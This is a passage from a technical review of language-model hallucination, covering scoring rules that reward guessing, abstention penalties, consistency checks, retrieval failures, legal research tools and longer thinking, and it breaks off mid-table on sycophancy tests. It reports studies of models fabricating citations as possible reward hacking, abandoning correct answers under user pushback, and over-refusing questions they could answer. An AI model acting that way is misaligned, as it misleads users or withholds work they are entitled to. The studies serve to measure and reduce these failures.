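err ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Suppose *sr* is 20% and *δ* is negligible. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of only about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. It assumes that the facts are random and independent, as birthdays roughly are.

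The bound does not explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Books and articles are usually mentioned on several websites, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks store information less reliably than databases do. Invented references are therefore a poor sign of missing knowledge, since some may be failures of recall.

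### How scoring rewards a guess

On most tests, an abstention scores no higher than a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular evaluations and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains factual errors.

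*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes choosing a confidence threshold *t*, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2), so answering with 80% confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while answering with 70% confidence loses 0.2.

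Two OpenAI models change places under this rule. These are the results from Kalai and colleagues' run of SimpleQA, with scores in points per 100 questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score at *t* = 0.5 (an error costs 1) | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 (an error costs 3) | −46.4 | −209.8 |

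GPT-5-mini scores higher with any penalty above about 0.08 points. Both models score below zero with the larger penalties, so a program that always abstained would beat them.

The models were not told of any penalty for errors when they gave these answers. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the scoring rule in every question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 than before but got only 5.8 more right, so about 9% of its extra guesses were correct. Most of its earlier abstentions were therefore sensible, even though they lowered its accuracy score.

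Some evaluations now penalise errors. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its index goes from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong answers but not refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In a recent ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but came third on the index with 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and Gemini, whose accuracy was at most 66%, answered no more than about 12% wrongly.

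Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as one component of the firm's main intelligence index. The firm also has a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets the model decline to answer. But the proposal is to penalise errors and also to tell the model how large the penalty is.

### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

A model scored only on accuracy certainly does better on average by guessing than by saying it does not know. It is harder to establish that this is why today's models guess, since a model might also invent an answer because it has learned to give users what they ask for.

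Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but don't separate them experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine. Some had well-known sources, some had obscure but real ones, and some had none. A model is unlikely to cite a source correctly in either of the last two cases, so a difference in its responses between them would suggest a cause other than inability.

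Across twelve open checkpoints from different stages of training, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models. Naboulsi had predicted before the experiment that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest, but it was not. Plain instruction-following could explain the results just as well, and Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training.

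In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*λ* for an error. With *λ* = 0, the usual scheme, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With *λ* = 1, it abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell below 2%.

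This is good evidence that the reward can make a model guess. It also fits with *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning on answers a program can check made models worse at abstaining, and that larger models were hardly better at it than smaller ones. Kalai and colleagues also argue that public leaderboards influence the choices developers make in training, which is plausible but has much less direct evidence.

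### Telling the model what an error costs

If a model guesses because it treats errors as unpenalized, stating the penalty should help. Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but they still scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

Mohamadi and colleagues got worse results from 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong, even when the prompt set the penalty for an error at 100 points. With that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 99% confident. The difference in questions may explain part of the contrast, since SimpleQA asks for obscure facts that a model can't work out.

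A rise in abstention doesn't show that a model is following the threshold rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 open checkpoints with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A developer who added the line and the penalty together might credit the penalty for an increase that came almost entirely from the line.

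Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. The model answers the question, then judges in a new chat whether the answer is correct. A program uses questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability, and passes on the answer only if the probability exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.5, the program passed on 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The "I abstain" line let through only 7%, of which 82% were right, and scored lower.

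The conversion doesn't reliably work on other questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, another set of short factual questions, it did worse than always abstaining at *t* = 0.75. Anyone who uses this method needs labelled questions like the ones their users ask.

### When a familiar name triggers an answer

Models have some internal signals that could help them abstain. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction, or feature, often corresponds to something a person can recognise. Their procedure was as follows:

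1. Ask the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Treat a name as known if at least two answers are right and as unknown if all are wrong. Leave out the rest.
2. Record which features are active at the last token of each name.
3. For each feature, take the share of known names that activate it and subtract the share of unknown names that do.
4. Find the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name is highest. Reverse the subtraction to find the best feature for unknown names.

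The "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. Both come from the model before its chat training, but they also affect the chat version. Amplifying the unknown feature made the two-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown feature's direction from the model's parameters, the model refused much less often.

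Amplifying the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. But overall, this lowered refusals only slightly, and effects were weaker in larger models. The steering was also strong, about twice the normal size of the activations. The experiments show that these features can control refusal, but not how often they cause invented answers in ordinary use.

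A model could recognise Kalai's name from research papers and still not know his birthday. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) describes this kind of error in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default in that model, and features for familiar names suppress them. The familiar-name features respond to the name, whether or not the model knows the particular fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model did not have a correct answer.

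A tester without access to the model's activations can ask the same question about a famous person and a made-up one. If the model says it does not know about the made-up person but invents facts about the famous one, the familiar name may be triggering the guess.

### Semantic entropy: do the answers agree?

A model that invents a birthday may give a different date each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies:

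1. Ask the same question several times, for example ten, with randomness on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, *p*ₖ. If the model's probabilities are available, use those to weight the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.
5. Flag the question if the entropy is above a threshold chosen on questions with known answers.

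Here are three invented examples:

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| When is Kalai's birthday? | 3 July four times, 15 June three times, 1 January twice, 30 September once | 1.85 |
| Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature? | Haruki Murakami ten times | 0 |

In the birthday example, the sum is 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.33, or 1.85 if the terms are not rounded first. Answers are grouped by meaning because otherwise ten different wordings of "Canberra" would count as ten separate answers, with an entropy of 3.32, and look like wild guessing.

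The last row shows a false answer that the method can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Their definition excludes an error that the model repeats consistently, although the model may also have made up that answer to fill a gap in its knowledge. High entropy doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact, because its answers can vary even when it has learned the fact.

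Kalai and colleagues' experiment with the four leading models included a simpler check of the same kind. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. They report scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors, and subtracting one from the other gives the approximate error rates:

| Model | Wrong before check | Wrong after check | Right before check | Right after check |
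|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

The check missed about a third of the errors for the first three models and about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. In those cases, the model gave two wrong answers and judged them consistent. More samples would catch some of these errors, but not the ones the model makes every time. The share of errors that show up as inconsistent answers can evidently differ a lot between models, so a developer should measure it before relying on this kind of check.

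The table also shows the incentive problem. The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, yet it lowered the plain accuracy of all four.

### Teaching new facts to stop the guessing

Suppose a company's chatbot invents details about its products. An obvious response is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here product questions with correct answers. This treats the invented answers as purely a knowledge problem, but each example also trains the model to answer confidently when it has no basis for the answer, which is the behaviour the company wants to stop.

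OpenAI cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), in which training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and then raised it. A developer who tests a model early in training could therefore see an improvement that further training would reverse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to abstain.

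To detect this damage, the developer should ask the model about facts that were not in the training examples and about products that don't exist, and compare the rate of invented answers before and after training. Testing it only on the products in those examples would not reveal the damage.

### Abstention training and the right answers it suppresses

Abstention training aims to reduce guessing directly. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual method. Developers ask the model many questions, keep the answers it gets right, and train it to decline the questions it gets wrong. The trained model may still guess too often, or it may abstain too much.

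The labels are a weak point because this recipe treats a failure to recall a fact as not knowing it. It teaches the model to decline questions it might have answered correctly if they were worded differently.

Even with a clean distinction between known and unknown facts, abstention has a price. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on harder mathematics problems. The table gives its results for three training penalties, and the points per 100 problems it would earn if an error cost 0, 1 or 10 points:

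| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, cost 0 | Score, cost 1 | Score, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Per 100 problems, the mild penalty removed about five errors and one right answer, while the harsh one removed almost nine errors and 26 right answers. The harsh penalty is worth using if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if the two are equal. On the logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every problem.

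Moon's attempt to train a model to follow stated thresholds suppressed even more right answers. A version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, learned from examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.75, it declined 94% to 95% of the questions that the original had answered correctly and with an estimated probability above 75%. But when Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words, the share of questions it answered rose from 1% to at least 93%. A developer who tested OLMo with only one prompt would therefore have misjudged it badly. Similar training worked better on a Qwen model, so the failure isn't universal.

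Researchers disagree about whether abstention training teaches a model to recognise what it does not know or just makes it more reluctant to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model became much better at declining unanswerable questions, with only a small rise in false refusals. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested the same model on questions with retrieved documents and found that it abstained more but attempted fewer answerable questions. It abstained on 87.7% of the questions where it should have, but attempted only 73.1% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly just as often and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions.

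*DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves models along the existing trade-off without improving it. The test was somewhat unfair to Abstain-R1, whose training had not included retrieved documents. But it shows that a higher abstention rate is weak evidence of better judgement unless the developer also counts the correct answers the model stops giving.

One way to estimate how often models abstain when they could have answered is to ask the declined questions again without the option to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) did this, and the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The paper calls the abstentions a bias rather than an inability. That is too strong, because models would get the same score if they knew the answers to about a third of the questions and guessed the rest. Whether abstaining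 is a mistake also depends on how serious an error would be. If each question had a 66% chance of a right answer, a model should answer if the required confidence is 50%, but abstain if it is 75%.

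## Retrieval and longer thinking as fixes for factual errors

Developers usually respond to factual errors by connecting the model to documents or a search engine, or by letting it think for longer. Retrieval suits errors caused by missing knowledge because it adds information, while longer thinking can only help the model use what is already in its parameters or prompt. Either fix can also change how readily the model declines to answer, and this side effect is sometimes larger than the intended one.

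### Where a retrieval system can fail

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a retrieval system of the kind that companies use and sorted its errors into 16 types, grouped by four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Example of a fault | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A program cuts the documents into short passages | A passage on typhoons mentions "the country" but not the Philippines, so a search for the Philippines misses it | Cut at sentence or section breaks, with some overlap |
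| Searching | The system finds passages that resemble the question | The question concerns two companies, but every passage found is about one of them | Fetch more passages, or add keyword search |
| Ranking | A second model reorders the passages and drops the lowest | The search finds a defendant's sentence, but the ranker puts that passage below the cut-off | Pass on more passages, or train the ranker on similar documents |
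| Answering | The language model writes an answer from what is left | The model adds two unrelated figures and reports a $50 million reduction in debts instead of $30 million | Use code for arithmetic, or check the answer against the passages |

The user sees a wrong or incomplete answer in all four cases, but only the last is a fault in the language model.

The system got 27% of 3,108 English questions about documents from finance, law and medicine wrong. A program then assigned each error to a stage, mostly by checking whether the passages needed for the answer were still present after each step. The researchers made two repairs. They cut the documents at sentence breaks, and they fetched more passages and passed more of them on.

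| Stage blamed | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 239 | 88 |
| Searching | 262 | 130 |
| Ranking | 59 | 28 |
| Answering | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

Of the original 832 errors, only 34 were invented content, which is what many people mean by hallucination, while 178 were misread passages. A developer who blamed the language model and replaced it would have left about two thirds of the errors untouched.

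The automatic labels are unreliable. When the researchers classified 377 of the errors by hand, their choice of stage matched the automatic label only 57.8% of the time. Of the 161 errors they traced to the search, the program labeled 40 as answering errors. The fall from 832 errors to 534 is better evidence that splitting and searching were causing errors.

For a single error, a tester can work backwards through the system, much as their program does:

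1. Read the passages that the model received. If they contain what it needed, the fault is in the answering.
2. If they don't, look at what the search found before ranking. If the right passage is there, the ranker dropped it.
3. Otherwise, find the right passage in the collection. If it is cut off or doesn't name its subject, blame the splitting. If it is clear on its own, blame the search.
4. If no document contains the answer, no repair to the system will help until someone adds one.

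### Could the fetched text have answered the question?

The first of these steps takes some judgement, because a passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if the information in the text supports a plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

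This test needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on live questions. But because the test doesn't check whether the text is correct, a sufficient text may be wrong. A web page that names Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate is sufficient, and a model that relies on it will give a false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) studies this problem in small models by replacing the right answer in a good passage with a plausible wrong one.

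Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking only whether the text contained the right answer matched the labels in 81%. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) shows how misleading that simpler check can be. When a system kept only the three best sentences of the retrieved text, those sentences still contained the right answer in 96% of cases, but the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 44%. False answers hardly changed (12% before, 13% after) because the model abstained instead, so a developer who tracked only false answers would have missed the drop in correct ones.

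The larger models that Joren and colleagues tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered well when the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. When it didn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often failed even when the text was sufficient. Better search would therefore have helped the larger models more than the smaller ones.

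Making a model abstain whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers. The larger models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly, mostly from what they had learned in training, though some were yes-or-no questions that a guess could get right. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the questions.

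### Does retrieval make a model guess more?

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. They suggest that any text at all may make a model more confident. But these figures cover all the questions, including those the documents enabled the model to answer, so part of the drop is desirable.

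*DeclineCraft* separates the two by using the video game Minecraft. Its document collection is the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. Of its 1,000 questions, 700 have answers in the collection, and 300 concern things that the wiki described only later. One asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. These are the averages for 27 models, some of them tested both with and without thinking:

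| | Correctly abstained on the 300 | Accuracy on the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search improved both accuracy and appropriate abstention. A retrieved list of armours that omits copper, for example, probably makes it easier for a model to notice that the information is missing. Further searches added almost no accuracy and made the models less likely to abstain when they should. GPT-OSS 120B rightly declined a question about the "Sulfur Cube" after one search, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

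Giving the models more passages had a similar effect. In eight of the models, going from five passages to ten raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.2% and lowered correct abstention from 52.4% to 49.9%. Leung and colleagues' repair also passed on more passages, so it may have the same drawback. Their system got many more questions right, but a developer who copies the repair should also test it on questions that the documents can't answer.

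Some models denied the premise of a question instead of abstaining or guessing a number. Qwen3 32B, for example, replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would therefore give zero points. *DeclineCraft* calls this a premise denial and doesn't count it as abstention, because the model's training can't cover later additions to the game. Such denials made up 32.4% of the replies to the 300 questions without retrieval and 13.8% with one search.

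With one search, Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83% of the 300 questions and Qwen3-Next on 13%. Neither size nor release date predicted a model's rate. The test included none of the leading models of late 2026, so their rates could be quite different.

### When documents suppress a fact the model knows

Retrieval can also reduce accuracy on questions the model can answer correctly without it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no documents. Its accuracy fell by about six percentage points when it was given documents and told to answer only from them. For example, it correctly said that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers when it had no documents, but replied that it did not have enough information when it had them. When given three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained on all 147 questions.

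The two prompts had to differ, since a model without documents can't follow an instruction to answer only from them. That instruction probably suppressed the answers more than the search did. *MuninAI* (2026) reports a similar loss with a fixed set of five documents, where the model ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

When a model given retrieved documents replies "not enough information", a developer may assume it lacks the knowledge and add more documents. Asking the same question without any documents takes a minute and shows whether the model can already answer it. If it can, the obvious fix is to allow answers that don't come from the documents. Someone building a medical or legal product might still prefer a refusal to an answer without a source.

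### Legal research tools

Sellers of legal research software made some of the boldest claims for retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at its rival Thomson Reuters said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they could not pick the ones the tools failed. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. For each hallucination, they compared the answer with the documents the tool had found and judged what had contributed to the error:

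| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, share of all answers | About 17% | About 33% | About 17% |
| Poor search, share of hallucinations | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The causes overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Thomson Reuters owns the second and third tools. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the three, but the two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions. When they did answer, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4, so part of retrieval's apparent benefit came from declining to answer.

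Westlaw's error rate was twice that of Lexis+ AI, and the difference seems to come from reasoning rather than search. Multiplying the rows shows that poor search contributed to errors in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI answers and 7% of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning contributed to errors in about 5% and 20%. Westlaw's tool often found useful documents and then misread them. In one case, it said a court had made a promise that actually came from the defendant, the company behind the game Second Life.

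These causes are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents a tool had found but not which parts of them the model received. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for false statements.

LexisNexis could keep its promise about citations and still mislead a lawyer. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI gave a false answer that linked to a real case another judge had decided.

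The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's tool, and LexisNexis presented the results as a victory over Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product and gave them access to the Westlaw tool. According to Magesh and colleagues, the company had refused three earlier requests for access. The Westlaw tool hallucinated more than the Thomson Reuters product they had originally tested.

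Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of questions its customers rarely ask. Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and do not claim to measure everyday error rates. But the company's reply includes no questions or graded answers for outsiders to check, and the tools also hallucinated on general legal questions like those on bar exams. A few months later, in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) conceded on the company's behalf that errors are hard to eliminate even with retrieval.

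A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, found higher accuracy. In July 2025, it put 200 questions from law firms to three specialist tools and to ChatGPT, which could search the web. The specialist tools were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The specialist tools had a clearer lead in citing good sources. All four scored higher overall than a group of lawyers working without AI.

None of the three specialist tools was in the earlier study, so the two tests can't show how much any product improved. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. The published scores may therefore make the industry's tools look better than they are.

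### Longer thinking often means more attempts

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without a search tool and varied how long the models thought. For most models, longer thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of false answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, rose by 25 points.

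Most of the new errors were on questions that the model had declined when it thought less, including 95% of those from gpt-oss-20b. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers when it thought longer, but 93% of the errors it avoided became abstentions, not right answers. Longer thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer, making gpt-oss-20b more willing and Grok-3 mini less.

Most of the models were instructed to answer only when sure. GPT-5 mini was not, because with that instruction it declined over 80% of the questions. Its 15-point rise was therefore measured without any instruction to abstain when unsure.

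Longer thinking can also make a model more confident in a wrong guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honour. It began with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details and ended fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also finds that invented facts in a model's thinking make a false final answer more likely.

Zhao and colleagues add that the wrong answer first appears 17% of the way through longer thinking, compared with 46% for shorter thinking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the longer thinking was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens.

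### Why thinking can recover facts and still add errors

These results seem to contradict the finding that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that leading models had stored but could not otherwise recall. Calderon and colleagues estimate that those models needed thinking to recall 10% to 20% of all the facts tested. *Thinking to Recall* also found such gains. It attributes them partly to related facts that the model brings up and partly to the extra computation that more tokens allow, whatever they contain.

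The studies' results differ partly because they made different comparisons. Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared some thinking with more. Zhao and colleagues note that turning thinking on can help even where adding more does not.

The studies also counted different things. Suppose a model that thinks briefly declines 100 questions. It has stored the answers to 20 of them and lacks the other 80. With more thinking, it recalls 10 of the stored answers and guesses wrongly on 50 of the rest:

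| | Brief thinking | Longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong | 0 | 50 |
| Declined | 100 | 40 |

Researchers could correctly report either that thinking recovered half of the stored facts or that it produced 50 new false answers, depending on which they studied. Accuracy alone would show only the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can do without outside information. Let *I* be the information that the trained model contains about the answer to a question, and *m* the number of equally likely answers. If abstentions count as errors, then however long the model thinks,

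error rate ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

For a birthday about which the model has no information, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the error rate is at least 88%. This bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, but it does not depend on the amount of thinking. If the model holds the fact, *I* equals log *m* and the bound is negative, so it sets no limit on accuracy. Thinking may then help, as it does with recall failures.

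In one experiment, GPT-5 mini answered questions that required hard-to-find documents. With a search tool, longer thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Longer thinking does not reliably improve a model's judgement about when to abstain, even when the model has documents. In *DeclineCraft*, turning on thinking without retrieval made 8 of 13 models significantly worse at abstaining and none significantly better. With one search, the effect varied by model, with correct abstention rising from 35% to 63% for Qwen3 8B but falling from 83% to 65% for Gemma 4 31B.

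How a model thinks may matter as well as how long it thinks. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 to 1.3 points, even though the model already thought before answering. The gain is small, but the phrase did not improve the same models' results in mathematics, which suggests that their training had prepared them less well for recalling facts than for mathematics.

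### Matching the fix to the factual failure

A developer can try retrieval and longer thinking on a small set of failed questions before building anything, as long as the set also includes questions the model should decline. It is best to reword a question before pasting in a passage that contains the answer, because the passage can correct the error whether the model failed to recall the fact or never knew it.

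| Failure | Fix expected to work | Fix expected to fail | Cheapest first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Retrieval from documents that contain it | Longer thinking without a search tool | Reword the question about ten times; if no reply is right, paste in a passage with the answer |
| The model holds the fact but does not recall it | Another wording, or switching thinking on | Training it to decline the questions it gets wrong | Reword the question, then ask it in reverse |
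| The model invents an answer to fill a gap | Training that penalises errors, or a filter for low-confidence answers | Longer thinking alone, which often adds attempts | Ask about a person or product that does not exist |
| The right passage exists, but the model never received it | Repairs to splitting, searching or ranking | A larger language model | Read the passages that the model received |
| The model received the right passage but misread it | A stronger model, or a check of the answer against the passage | Fetching more documents | Supply only the right passage and ask again |
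| The documents lack the answer, but the model answers from them anyway | A sufficiency check combined with the model's confidence | More searches of the same documents | Ask about something newer than the documents |
| The model knows the answer but declines because the documents lack it | Permission to use its own knowledge | More documents on related subjects | Ask again without any documents |

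## Sycophancy: did the model give way, or did it not know?

A model can recall a fact and still give a wrong answer because the user seems to believe something else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this with 15 famous poems. Five AI assistants could name the poet of every one. But when the researchers asked for an analysis of each poem and attributed it to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently repeated the mistake. In one example, an assistant that knew John Donne wrote "Song" attributed it to Sylvia Plath after the user did.

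Anyone who saw only that second conversation would think the model didn't know who wrote the poem. A developer might then add poetry to the training data or connect a search tool, even though the model already knew the answer. To tell whether the model gave way or didn't know, the developer has to ask the same question without the user's opinion.

### How training on approval can teach agreement

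Developers often show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write replies that this model rates highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer replies that agree with the user, using 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted people's choices from these features. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, but each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by about 6% at most. People were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

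Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where they had preferred the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer to an MMLU question, the models switched to it between 22% and 55% of the time.

But approval can't be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of training. Models with only pre-training already shifted towards a claim in the prompt. Later training added a tendency to give up an answer in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their right answers, while every further-trained checkpoint abandoned them more often.

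The models showed this tendency as soon as they had learned to imitate example replies, before any training on preferences. Preference training then weakened it in the Tülu 3 models and strengthened it in the OLMo 2 models. A developer who attributes a model's sycophancy to the preference data may therefore be blaming the wrong stage of training.

### The paired pressure test

To measure how often a model gives way, a tester puts the same questions to it under five conditions:

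| Condition | What the user writes | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature? | Right and wrong answers |
| Wrong belief stated | The same question, with "I think it was Haruki Murakami" | Right answers that become wrong |
| Pushback on a right answer | "I don't think that's right", after the model names Jon Fosse | Right answers abandoned |
| Pushback on a wrong answer | The same words, after the model names Murakami | Wrong answers corrected |
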